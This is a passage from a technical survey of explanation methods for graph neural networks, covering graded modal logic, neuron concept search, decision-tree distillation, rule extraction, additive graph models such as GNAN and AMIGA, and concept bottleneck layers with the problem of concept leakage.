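A probe predicts a statistic from a node's whole vector. One can also take a single entry of the vector, called a neuron, and find the nodes where its value is high. These are often the nodes that meet a condition on degree, such as "the node has at most seven neighbours". Several methods look for such conditions in single neurons or in the whole model, and some combine them into rules.

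### Counting neighbours in logic

One round of message passing is enough to check a condition on degree. Logicians write such conditions in graded modal logic, where the formula $\Diamond_k\,p$ holds at a node if at least $k$ of its neighbours have property $p$. The symbol $\top$ stands for a property that every node has, so $\Diamond_3\top$ means "degree at least 3" and $\Diamond_2\top\wedge\neg\Diamond_3\top$ means "degree exactly 2". Formulas can be nested, so $\Diamond_1\Diamond_3\top$ holds at a node with at least one neighbour of degree 3 or more. They can also include node features. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example $p_1\wedge\Diamond_2\,p_2$, which in a molecule could mean "a carbon atom with at least two oxygen neighbours".

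Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2026), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, turn such formulas into the weights of a GNN. Let $h_u$ be 1 if node $u$ has property $p$ and 0 if it does not. A layer for $\Diamond_k\,p$ then computes

$$h'_v=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in\mathcal N(v)}h_u-k+1\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\min(\max(0,x),1).$$

If a node has $k$ or more suitable neighbours, the expression in brackets is at least 1, and $\sigma$ caps it at 1. With fewer, the expression is 0 or negative, and $\sigma$ returns 0. Two such layers evaluate $\Diamond_1\Diamond_3\top$ on the five-node example graph. The first starts with 1 at every node and subtracts 2 from each node's degree, which leaves 1 at node c and 0 everywhere else after $\sigma$ is applied. The second has $k=1$ and subtracts nothing, so it gives 1 to the neighbours of c, which are a,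 b and d. A layer can also compute "not" as $1-h$ and "and" as $\sigma(h_1+h_2-1)$, which is 1 only if both conditions hold.

The correspondence also works in the other direction for what Cuenca Grau and colleagues call bounded GNNs, whose aggregation step counts neighbours with the same vector only up to some fixed number. Every bounded GNN that classifies nodes is equivalent to some formula of graded modal logic, and every such formula is equivalent to some bounded GNN.

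Most GNNs in use are not bounded. An ordinary sum distinguishes 50 neighbours from 51. It also lets a model test whether a node has more neighbours of one type than another, which no formula of this logic can express. For models that average, *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) uses a logic with conditions on proportions, such as "at least half of the neighbours". A rule that begins "at least three neighbours" is therefore a natural description of a model that sums but a poor description of one that averages.

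### What a neuron responds to

In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) searched for descriptions of the neurons in four GNNs, each with 64 neurons in its last round of message passing. The search had five steps.

1. List base concepts that a non-expert can understand. For social networks these are "degree greater than X", for many values of X, and conditions on the neighbours' degrees. For molecules they include the chemical elements.
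2. Run the model on the training graphs and mark the nodes where the neuron's value is above a threshold.
3. Score every base concept by how well the nodes that satisfy it match the marked nodes.
4. Keep the ten best, join each of them to every base concept or its negation with "and" or "or", and score the results. Repeating this step, which computer scientists call a beam search, gives longer formulas without trying every combination.
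5. Take the formula with the highest score as the neuron's description.

If $C$ is the set of nodes that satisfy the concept, $N$ the set of marked nodes and $h_v$ the neuron's value at node $v$, the score for one graph is

$$\frac{|C\cap N|}{|C\cup N|}\times\frac{\sum_{v\in C}h_v}{\sum_v h_v}.$$

The first factor is the overlap of the two sets, and the second is the share of the neuron's total activity that falls on nodes satisfying the concept. The final score is an average over graphs.

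The two-round sum on the example graph can serve as a neuron. Its values are 5, 5, 6, 4 and 2, and a threshold of 3 marks nodes a to d. These are exactly the nodes with degree greater than 1, so the first factor is 1. They hold 20 of the total of 22, so the score is 0.91. If the model subtracts 2 from every value, as a bias term might, the values become 3, 3, 4, 2 and 0, and the score rises to 1. The neuron still gives a and d different values, although both have degree 2. A score of 1 means that the concept describes where the neuron is active, but not how strongly.

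The clearest results came from IMDB-Binary, a set of 1,000 graphs without node features. Each graph shows the colleagues of one actor, with links between people who appeared in the same film, and the model predicts whether the genre is action or romance. Rules that used only degree reached a score of 1 for many neurons. Neuron 21 is active at nodes with degree at most 7 and strongly indicates action, while neuron 12 is active at nodes with degree at most 5 and strongly indicates romance. All members of a film's cast are linked to each other, so the degree of a person who appears in only one of the films is one less than the size of its cast. For such people, the two thresholds correspond to casts of up to eight and up to six. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the model separates the genres by small differences in the size of these groups.

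The base concepts for IMDB-Binary were all about degree, so the search could only describe neurons in terms of degree. The high scores are still evidence that degree determines where these neurons are active, because the scores could have been low. It is less clear how the model uses that information. At a node with four links, both neurons are active and push the prediction in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on the sizes of their values and on the output weights, which the two conditions leave out. Some neurons that detect a high-degree node have positive weights for both genres, so they do little to separate the genres.

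Neurons also duplicate one another. In the model for MUTAG, at least three neurons respond to the chemical group NO₂. Removing one of them may change little because the others remain, so Xuanyuan and colleagues rejected removal as a measure of a neuron's importance. They instead measured how differently a neuron contributes to the two classes. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, the most important neurons by this measure had description scores of around 0.5, well below the perfect scores on IMDB-Binary.

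Longer training made neurons harder to describe. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained models on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary for between 1 and 400 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the average score generally fell with more epochs. On MUTAG, models trained for 100 and 400 epochs were equally accurate on test graphs but differed considerably in their scores. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs while the scores fell only slightly. After that, the scores dropped sharply and accuracy barely changed.

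One possible reason is that the values in an untrained model already follow degree closely, and training moves the neurons away from the simple conditions on the list. A lower score might also mean that a neuron has come to respond to something equally simple that isn't on the list. Telling these explanations apart would require a wider set of base concepts.

### A decision tree in each round

A list of neuron descriptions doesn't show how the model combines the neurons. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) make every step readable by changing the model. They first train a GNN that represents each node by one of at most ten states instead of a vector of arbitrary numbers. Adding up the neighbours' states then counts how many neighbours are in each state. Next, they record the inputs and outputs of every update and fit a decision tree to each one. The trees replace the learned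 functions, so the new model consists only of trees. A tree can branch on which state a node is in, whether the node has more than a certain number of neighbours in a given state, or whether more of its neighbours are in one state than in another.

One test was Tree-Cycles, an artificial benchmark introduced with GNNExplainer. Rings of six nodes are attached to a balanced binary tree, and the model has to decide which nodes belong to a ring. The decision trees reached 100% accuracy without detecting rings. In a balanced binary tree, the root has degree 2, the nodes below it have degree 3, and those at the bottom have degree 1. In a ring, every node has degree 2 except the one attached to the tree. The first round marks the nodes of degree 2, and the second marks nodes with such a neighbour, which include all six nodes of every ring. After two rounds, no node has received information from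 the far side of its ring, three links away.

The rule needs refining because, taken literally, it also selects the two nodes just below the root. More importantly, it would fail on other graphs. If a chain of six nodes hung from the tree in place of a ring, each would have a neighbour of degree 2, and the rule would assign them all to a ring. An ordinary GNN without node features cannot avoid this error entirely, because a node in the middle of a long enough chain receives the same messages as a node on a ring.

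Many papers score an explanation method on this benchmark by whether it highlights the whole ring, which penalises a faithful explanation of a model that uses the shortcut. The trees prove that the task allows the shortcut, but not that other GNNs trained on Tree-Cycles use it.

*GraphChef* (Müller, Faber and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same method, measures how well degree predicts labels without message passing. The paper compares the accuracy of GIN, the GNN that sums over neighbours, with that of a single decision tree given node features, first alone and then with degrees. For graph classification, the tree received the number of nodes of each type and of each degree.

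| Dataset | Single tree, no degrees | Single tree with degrees | GIN | One pruned tree per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 59% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| IMDB-Binary | 57% | 71% | 69% | 69% |
| Reddit-Binary | 75% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| MUTAG | 83% | 85% | 88% | 85% |
| Mutagenicity | 71% | 72% | 81% | 74% |

On IMDB-Binary, a tree that only counts nodes by degree is as accurate as the full GNN, which is consistent with the neurons that Xuanyuan and colleagues found. On Tree-Cycles, a node's own degree gives 84% accuracy, and its neighbours' degrees account for most of the rest. The readable version loses the most accuracy on Mutagenicity, a larger set of molecules than MUTAG, where it scores seven points below GIN.

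Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains an NO₂ group, so the presence of NO₂ cannot separate the mutagenic molecules from the rest, although the number of NO₂ groups might. Several papers nevertheless treat its presence as the correct reason for predicting that a molecule is mutagenic. Müller and colleagues' trees instead count the atoms that have three neighbours of degree 2 or more, and predict "mutagenic" if there are at least four. This rule is 89% accurate. Two rings that share a bond have two such atoms where they join, so the count rises with the number of fused rings. Lu and colleagues had also found that the number of fused rings separates the classes.

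In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) fit decision trees round by round to an ordinary GNN, with counting conditions as the splits. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, their method found a rule that is over 99% accurate and only checks whether a molecule has more or fewer than 12 atoms, which a highlighted subgraph could hardly express. This accuracy is measured against the true labels rather than the GNN's predictions, because the aim was a readable classifier for the data, with the GNN as a guide. When their logic could express the true rule, the trees were more accurate than the GNN, so they did not reproduce all of its mistakes.

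### Rules for an existing model

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogicXGNN*, extract rules from a trained GNN and judge them against the GNN's outputs. Their method gives every node a code for the shape of its surroundings, out to as many steps as the model has rounds of message passing. It then fits a decision tree to the model's whole-graph vectors to find the few entries that best predict the model's output, and a threshold for each. Since a graph's vector is the average of its nodes' vectors, the method applies the same thresholds to single nodes. Each combination of a shape and a pattern of high and low entries becomes a condition, which a graph meets if at least one of its nodes has that combination. A second tree combines these conditions into rules for each class, and further trees express the conditions in terms of node features.

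In an example with five small graphs, the resulting rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if any node has degree exactly 2, and to class 0 otherwise.

The shape codes can record differences that the model cannot detect. In the five-node example graph, a and d both have two neighbours, and a single round without node features gives them the same vector. Their codes differ because a's neighbours are linked to each other and d's are not. A rule could therefore include a triangle that has no effect on the model.

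Geng and colleagues also criticise how earlier methods were evaluated. GLGExplainer (2023) and GraphTrail (2024) group parts of graphs into abstract concepts, find a formula over these concepts that predicts the GNN's output, and show the user one typical subgraph for each concept. Agreement with the GNN is computed using only the formula, so the score stays high even if the subgraphs are wrong. On BBBP, a dataset of drugs that do or don't pass from the blood into the brain, GraphTrail agreed with the GNN 97% of the time by this measure, but none of the subgraphs it displayed was chemically valid. Geng and colleagues traced the fault to a step in GraphTrail's code, marked "Incorrect" in a programmer's comment, that assigns elements to atoms by their position in a list.

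They propose a score called data-grounded fidelity, or $\text{Fid}_D$, which tests the rules in the form the user sees. For each test graph $G$, one checks which class's rule the graph satisfies and compares that class, $\hat y(G)$, with the GNN's prediction $y(G)$:

$$\text{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb 1[\hat y(G)=y(G)]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if not. A graph that satisfies no rule, or the rules of several classes, counts as a mismatch. The weights $w$ give rarer classes more influence. In the invented example used earlier to explain kappa, the rule agreed with the model on 94% of the graphs the model put in class A and 75% of those it put in class B. If the weights make both classes count equally, $\text{Fid}_D$ is the average of these percentages, 84%, while plain agreement is 90%.

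The table gives both kinds of score as percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, $\text{Fid}_D$ | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, $\text{Fid}_D$ | LogicXGNN, $\text{Fid}_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | No rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
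| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

When both classes count equally, a rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GraphTrail's rule for BBBP assigns every molecule to the same class because its subgraphs are invalid and no real molecule contains them. Scores can fall below 50% because ambiguous cases count as errors. LogicXGNN's score of 74.2% on IMDB-Binary is only about halfway between 50% and perfect agreement. On three larger collections, where the older methods did not finish within 12 hours, LogicXGNN scored 87.4% for Reddit threads, 65.0% for GitHub users and 59.7% for users of the streaming site Twitch.

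The comparison is somewhat biased towards LogicXGNN. A graph can satisfy one of LogicXGNN's conditions through a general rule about node features, whereas the older methods need an exact match with a displayed subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report the best result over several tree depths.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. On BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset, LogicXGNN scored 100% for two GNN designs that were each only 47.5% accurate. Both GNNs had probably learned to give every graph the same answer, which a rule can reproduce without using any property of the graph.

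### When rules stop being readable

"Degree at most 7" is easy to apply to a new graph, but rules for real models soon become harder. Nesting is one cause. Pluska and colleagues work through the formula

$$\Diamond_2\,\neg\big(\Diamond_1\,p\wedge\neg\Diamond_2\,p\big),$$

which holds at a node with at least two neighbours that do not each have exactly one neighbour with property $p$. This describes only two rounds, and most readers would need to draw the graph to check it. The layered trees of Müller and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by giving each intermediate result its own state, so that the second round can refer to "nodes in state 2" without repeating the condition. Merging the layers into a single tree can be much worse. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) proves that for some small trees applied repeatedly across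 a graph, the size of any equivalent single tree grows faster than every polynomial in the number of nodes.

The trees can also contain many thresholds. Before pruning, those for Mutagenicity had 375 decision points on average. Müller and colleagues removed the ones that did not improve accuracy on held-out graphs, which left 91, and accepting a further small loss of accuracy reduced the number to 50. On IMDB-Binary, the same pruning cut the trees from 218 decision points to 29 with no loss of accuracy, but 29 is still far more than the two thresholds that make the neuron descriptions appealing.

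An exact translation can be unreadable even for a tiny model. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) converts a GNN into logic efficiently by allowing weighted sums inside the formulas. One neuron in its example is active if

$$[p_1]+2[p_2]-3\,\#p_1+4\,\#p_2+5\ge1,$$

where $[p]$ is 1 if the node has property $p$ and 0 if not, and $\#p$ is the number of its neighbours that do. That is the neuron's own arithmetic in another notation, and in the next round $\#$ counts neighbours that satisfy inequalities like this one.

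Graded modal logic has no weighted sums, but it can require extremely long lists of alternatives. The formula that Cuenca Grau and colleagues construct for a bounded GNN joins with "or" a full description of every kind of surroundings the model accepts. They also give an upper limit on how many different vectors a node can have. If there are $s$ possible vectors before a round and the aggregation counts up to $k$, there are at most

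$$s\,(k+1)^s$$

after it. With one yes-or-no feature and counting up to 2, the limit is 2 at the start, 18 after one round and about 7 billion after two. A trained model may produce only a tiny fraction of these, and a much shorter formula may be equivalent, but the general construction does not find it.

The alternative is to accept a short rule that is only usually right. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) gives the example of a GNN that classifies people in a social network, for which "at least 3 violinist friends" might be a probable explanation. The paper studies how hard it is to count the graphs of a given size in which a formula holds. Such counts could show that the rule implies the GNN's answer in, say, over 80% of all graphs with 42 nodes. But an implication also holds wherever its condition is false, so a rule that almost never applies would get a high figure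 whatever the GNN answers. One would also need to know how often the GNN gives that answer for people who do have at least three violinist friends. The count also gives unrealistic graphs the same weight as realistic ones, so the figure for real social networks could be quite different.

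## Models built so that their structural terms can be read

Surrogates, probes and extracted rules all describe a finished model, and any of them can be wrong about it. One can avoid this kind of error by building the model so that its prediction is a sum, or another short function, of terms that a person can inspect. The explanation is then the model's own arithmetic. (Some designs described as self-explaining only highlight a subgraph and pass it to an ordinary neural network, and researchers have found such highlights unfaithful.)

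### One curve per feature and one for distance

Statisticians have long used additive models for tables of data. A generalized additive model computes

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k f_k(x_k)\Big),$$

where each shape function $f_k$ is a learned curve that turns one variable into its contribution to a score, and $\sigma$ can turn the total into a probability. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, extended the idea to graphs. Their Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN) has one shape function for each node feature and a single function $\rho$ for distance. The score of node $i$ for feature $k$ is

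$$[h_i]_k=\sum_{j\in V}\frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\;\rho\Big(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\Big)\,f_k(x_{jk}),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two nodes and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from $i$. Small neural networks compute $\rho$ and the $f_k$, but each of them takes in one number and returns one number, so a plot captures it completely. Adding up the scores over features gives a prediction for the node, and adding up over nodes as well gives one for the graph. There are no rounds of message passing, since every node receives a contribution from every other node in one step.

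Dividing by $n_i(d)$ means that GNAN averages over the nodes at each distance. If all nodes have the same feature, with $f=1$, the score of node $i$ is therefore just

$$\rho(1)+\rho(\tfrac12)+\dots+\rho\Big(\tfrac{1}{1+\text{ecc}(i)}\Big),$$

where $\text{ecc}(i)$ is the node's eccentricity. In the five-node example graph, c and d both have eccentricity 2, so they get the same score despite having degrees 3 and 2. GNAN cannot compute degree from constant features, which one round of summing does easily. On the other hand, it can tell the cube from the Wagner graph, because their nodes have different eccentricities, and message passing cannot. A researcher who wants degree or the clustering coefficient in the explanation can supply it as a node feature, and GNAN will learn a curve for it.

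For the Mutagenicity dataset, where each node's only feature is its atom type (one of 14), a single figure can show the whole model, which consists of a value for each atom type, a curve for distance and a bias term of −5.6672. According to Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, calcium, sodium and lithium raise the predicted risk that a molecule causes mutations, nitrogen and phosphorus lower it slightly, and distant atoms matter less than near ones.

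### Three faults of the design

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues find three faults in GNAN. The first is that a node's score mixes its own feature contributions with those of other nodes. Suppose two linked nodes p and q have feature contributions of 1 and 0, and $\rho$ is 1 for a node itself and 0.5 for its neighbour. Then p scores 1 and q scores 0.5, even though q's own features contribute nothing to the prediction.

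This fault lies in how one reads the scores. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also give a formula that adds up what a node contributes to all the others, which yields 1.5 for p and 0 for q. Both readings give the same total of 1.5. Even the second reading does not describe p alone, because the 1.5 depends on how far away the other nodes are.

The second fault is that GNAN represents graph structure only by the distances between nodes, so it gives $K_{3,3}$ and the triangular prism the same score, whatever curves it learns.

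Finally, GNAN multiplies features and distance together. With $f(x)=3+x$ and $\rho(t)=2+t$, the product is

$$6+2x+3t+xt,$$

which contains a constant, an effect of the feature, an effect of distance and a joint effect, and the two plots show none of them separately. One could also double $f$ and halve $\rho$ without changing any prediction, so the height of a single curve means little. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also plot the products for every atom type and distance. That settles the scale but leaves the effects mixed.

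### A filter in place of the distance curve

In 2025 Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, presented a lighter model, G-NAMRFF. It first mixes each node's features with those of the nodes around it,

$$\tilde X=\sum_{h=0}^{R}\alpha_h\tilde L^hX,\qquad \tilde L=I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2},$$

and then applies one curve to each mixed feature and adds up the results. Each curve is a weighted sum of cosines with fixed random frequencies, so training has to find only the weights and the few coefficients $\alpha_h$. With 100 features this takes about 10,000 learned numbers, while GNAN needs about 1.7 million. G-NAMRFF also ran on a large graph of products on which GNAN ran out of memory.

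Reddy and colleagues interpret $\alpha_h$ as the importance of nodes $h$ links away, which is not quite right because $\tilde L^h$ also includes shorter walks. For example, if the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, expanding the powers gives a weight of 1.75 for the node's own features, −1 for one-step walks and 0.25 for two-step walks. The model therefore subtracts the neighbours' features even though all the coefficients are positive.

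Both additive models, GNAN and G-NAMRFF, were trained on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers about diabetes with word frequencies as node features. In GNAN, the word "children" counts against type 1 diabetes and towards gestational diabetes. In G-NAMRFF, it counts most strongly towards type 1, which Reddy and colleagues consider medically sensible. The models' results for molecules also differ, with nitrogen among the atoms that most increase predicted mutagenicity in G-NAMRFF. As with the contradictory curves for blood vessels, a plot that represents a model exactly may still be wrong about the data.

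### Motifs in place of distances

AMIGA, which Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces distances with motif counts. Its name stands for Attribute-Motif Interaction Graph Additive model. It starts with the 29 connected patterns of three to five nodes and counts each of them in the training graphs. It then rewires every training graph 500 times, swapping the ends of links so that each node keeps its degree, and counts again. For each pattern it computes

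$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of rewired sets with at least as many occurrences}}{501}.$$

AMIGA corrects for testing 29 patterns at once and keeps those with $p$ of at most 0.05. That leaves 4 motifs for Mutagenicity, 7 for NCI1 (another set of molecules) and 21 for PROTEINS. The counting takes under 0.6 seconds for most of the datasets because the graphs are small. The selection doesn't use the labels and keeps only patterns that are more common than expected by chance, so AMIGA could miss a pattern whose absence distinguishes two classes.

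Each node $v$ then has its features $x_v$ and a list $c_v$ of how many occurrences of each motif it belongs to, on a rescaled logarithmic scale. The score of a graph is

$$s(G)=\beta_0+\sum_{v\in V}\big[F(x_v)+S(c_v)+A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\big].$$

$F$ is the feature channel, $S$ is the structural channel, and the product $AB$ is the interaction channel, which allows the same motif to matter differently for different atoms. Each of the four terms is a sum of curves. $F$ and $A$ have one curve per feature, and $S$ and $B$ have one per motif. The product therefore needs $d+M$ curves to model interactions between $d$ features and $M$ motifs, while a separate function for every pair would require $dM$ functions.

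### Centring the channels

This formula alone does not determine how much each channel contributes. Adding 1 to $F$ and subtracting 1 from $S$ changes no prediction. Replacing $A$ with $A+1$ and $S$ with $S-B$ changes none either, but it moves a structural effect into the interaction. AMIGA prevents this by requiring that each of the four functions average zero over the training data, for example

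$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|V(G)|}\sum_{v\in V(G)}F(x_v)=0.$$

The average is taken within each graph first and then across the set $\mathcal D$ of training graphs. Without the first step, a graph with 90 nodes would have nine times as much influence as a graph with 10. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues prove that under this rule there is only one way to divide a node's score among the three channels.

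The division still depends on the averages one chooses as the reference. In the earlier product $(3+x)(2+t)$, the effect of the feature is $2x$ if both variables average zero. If $x$ averages 1 and $t$ averages 2, centring gives

$$16+4(x-1)+4(t-2)+(x-1)(t-2),$$

and the same function now has a feature effect twice as steep. AMIGA's reference also treats features and motif counts as independent, so it includes combinations that no real molecule contains.

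When motif counts determine each other, the curves inside a channel can remain ambiguous, as can the weights of a linear surrogate. An interaction can likewise be divided among the feature-motif pairs in different ways. Doubling $A$ and halving $B$ also leaves every prediction unchanged, but this does not affect the explanation, which uses only their product.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues used 2,000 random graphs of 12 nodes to test whether AMIGA finds the right channels. Each graph's target value was the sum of three known effects: a feature effect, an effect of open chains, and an interaction between a second feature and triangles. AMIGA received only the total for each graph. Its typical errors for the three effects at single nodes were 0.088, 0.037 and 0.065, on effects of up to 3. The conditions were favourable because the model received the two correct motifs in advance and the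 features were unrelated to the links.

### A molecule worked through

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues show the full calculation for one molecule in Mutagenicity:

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Feature channel | −0.70 |
| Structural channel | 0.12 |
| Interaction channel | −2.25 |
| Constant $\beta_0$ | 0.67 |
| **Total** | **−2.16** |

Most of the total comes from three bromine atoms. Each contributes −0.87 across all channels, of which −0.64 comes from the interaction between bromine and one of the four motifs. A fluorine atom's score rises through the interaction channel because the atom is part of the same motif. A nitrogen atom contributes −0.40 through its atom type alone.

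A score of −2.16 corresponds to a probability of about 10% for label 1, which in this version of the dataset means "not mutagenic". The model therefore gives the molecule a 90% chance of causing mutations, and the bromine atoms are evidence for mutagenicity. If Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained GNAN on the same labels without swapping them, their plot also has to be read with "mutagenic" and "not mutagenic" reversed. Nitrogen would then be evidence for mutagenicity in all three additive models, but lithium would have opposite effects in GNAN and G-NAMRFF.

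### What readability costs in accuracy

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues compared the additive models with ordinary GNNs on ten datasets, trying 30 settings for each kind of model. The table shows results for eight of the datasets, with GIN as the ordinary GNN. It gives AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for probes), where higher is better, for some datasets and mean absolute error, where lower is better, for the others.

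| Dataset | Measure | GIN | GNAN | G-NAMRFF | AMIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.828 |
| NCI1 | AUROC | 0.868 | 0.651 | 0.734 | 0.768 |
| PROTEINS | AUROC | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.786 | 0.733 |
| PTC-MR | AUROC | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.574 |
| BA-Reg 1 | Error | 108.4 | 372.1 | 441.2 | 4.2 |
| BA-Reg 2 | Error | 0.17 | 8.87 | 4.91 | 0.01 |
| Crippen | Error | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
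| QM9, polarisability | Error | 0.44 | 2.66 | 3.46 | 3.35 |

AMIGA's AUROC is four points lower than GIN's on Mutagenicity and ten points lower on NCI1. On PROTEINS, GNAN scores slightly higher than GIN, but the gap is no larger than the variation between runs. All the scores on PTC-MR are close to chance.

AMIGA's large advantage on the two BA-Reg datasets is weak evidence of how well it works on real data. The target in BA-Reg 1 is the sum of the node features inside a planted house pattern, and the target in BA-Reg 2 is the number of planted houses. Both are sums over the members of a five-node motif, which is exactly the form of AMIGA's terms. Adding the interaction channel to the feature channel lowers the error on BA-Reg 1 from 449.5 to 10.4.

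Leaving out channels also shows how much structure matters on real molecules. On Mutagenicity, the feature channel alone reaches an AUROC of 0.755, slightly higher than GNAN with its distance curve, so distances seem to have added nothing. Adding the motif channels raises AUROC to 0.828. On NCI1, AUROC rises from 0.642 with the feature channel alone to 0.768 with all three channels.

AMIGA does worse than GNAN on two of the ten datasets, PROTEINS and the polarisability of molecules in QM9. The centring is a likely cause. Suppose molecules consist of carbon and hydrogen, on average in equal shares. Centring then gives the two atom types opposite values, so a molecule with ten of each and a molecule with twenty of each both get a feature total of zero. AMIGA has no term for the number of nodes, and polarisability grows with the size of a molecule. If size also helps to tell enzymes from other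 proteins, the missing term would explain the result on PROTEINS too. Adding it would be a simple fix and leave the model just as readable.

Other comparisons disagree about how much accuracy is lost. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues conclude that GNAN is as accurate as ordinary GNNs, and on Mutagenicity their GNAN beats GIN by 72.2% to 69.4%. But Jeon and Park (2025), in *GDLNN*, got 81.0% from GIN on the same dataset, about the same as Müller and colleagues did, so GNAN probably beat a weak GIN. Reddy and colleagues report only 50.9% for GNAN on NCI1, where Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had reported 76.9%. Because results differ this much between papers, models should be compared only within a single study, preferably one that tuned every model with equal care.

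Readable models can also outperform black-box ones. *FraudGNAM* (Lee and Kim, 2026) builds a fraud score from separate terms for features, pairs of features and spectral bands, which measure how smoothly or abruptly values change across links. It had a higher AUROC than the strongest black-box competitor on five of seven fraud datasets. A fraud investigator may still find a spectral band harder to understand than a node's degree.

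### A bottleneck of structural concepts

A concept bottleneck restricts only one step of the calculation, whereas additive models restrict every step. A powerful network first predicts scores for a list of named concepts, and a simple final layer then predicts the class from those scores alone. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added such a layer to GIN in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*. Their method has four steps.

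1. List every kind of surroundings that a node can have in the dataset, out to four links. These are the colours of the 1-WL test after one to four rounds, so GIN is able to recognise all of them.
2. For each of the four depths, keep the 64 kinds whose counts tell most about the class. This gives 256 concepts.
3. Compute each graph's true concept scores. If $n_j$ is the number of nodes with surroundings of kind $j$, the score at that depth is $n_j/\sqrt{\sum_i n_i^2}$.
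4. Train GIN and a linear final layer together, with penalties for wrong concept scores and for large weights in the final layer.

After one round on the five-node example graph, three nodes have degree 2, one has degree 3 and one has degree 1, so the scores are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.30. A graph made of two separate copies of this one would get the same scores, because the formula depends only on the proportions. In a second version, a small language model learns a vector for each concept, and similarities between vectors replace this formula. The final layer is still as readable, but the scores are no longer simple functions of counts.

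| Dataset | GIN | Bottleneck, counts | Bottleneck, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DHFR | 82.6% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| PROTEINS | 76.2% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| IMDB-Binary | 64.3% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| COLLAB | 79.3% | 82.4% | 82.8% |

The bottleneck appears to improve accuracy on most datasets, but Niu and colleagues tuned their own model and ran the others with default settings.

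An advantage of named concepts is that a person can correct them. On DHFR, a set of molecules tested against an enzyme, Niu and colleagues edited the concept scores of misclassified molecules, which corrected 12 predictions and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. They edited only molecules they knew to be misclassified, so the edits could not introduce errors. With the language-model version, they changed the final layer's weights for two concepts that correspond to known ring systems. Changing the weights for one concept corrected 11 predictions and introduced 6 errors, changing those for the other corrected 8 and introduced 5, and changing both corrected 15 and introduced 8. The net gain of 7 from changing both is less than the sum of the separate net gains, 5 and 3, although Niu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the concepts work in synergy.

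### Leakage through concept scores

Even when the final layer is readable, the concept scores can contain more information than their names suggest. Suppose the score for "contains a six-node ring" should be 1 for every molecule with such a ring, but GIN outputs 0.99 for the toxic ones and 0.97 for the others. Both scores look like "yes", but a weight of 100 turns the 0.02 gap into 2 points in the final layer's output. The explanation would attribute the prediction to the ring, although the model had detected toxicity in some other way.

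Researchers call this leakage. In the definition given by *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a concept leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

meaning that the predicted score $\hat C_i$ has more mutual information with the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show both kinds with an artificial task in which the class is 1 if either of two concepts is present. When the penalty for wrong concept scores was weak, the score for the first concept strongly predicted the second concept and the class.

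Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including an incomplete list of concepts, weak penalties for wrong scores and scores that can hold too much detail. Training the two parts separately and rounding every concept to yes or no makes leakage impossible. The layer of Niu and colleagues instead trains both parts together and passes on continuous scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that joint training caused significant leakage in earlier work even when the concepts were uncorrelated.

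When Niu and colleagues replaced the selected concepts with random ones, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on DHFR and 1.1 on MUTAG. Either the random concepts are nearly as informative as the selected ones, or GIN leaks information about the class through its scores for whichever concepts it is given. Training the final layer on the true scores of the random concepts would help to distinguish these explanations.

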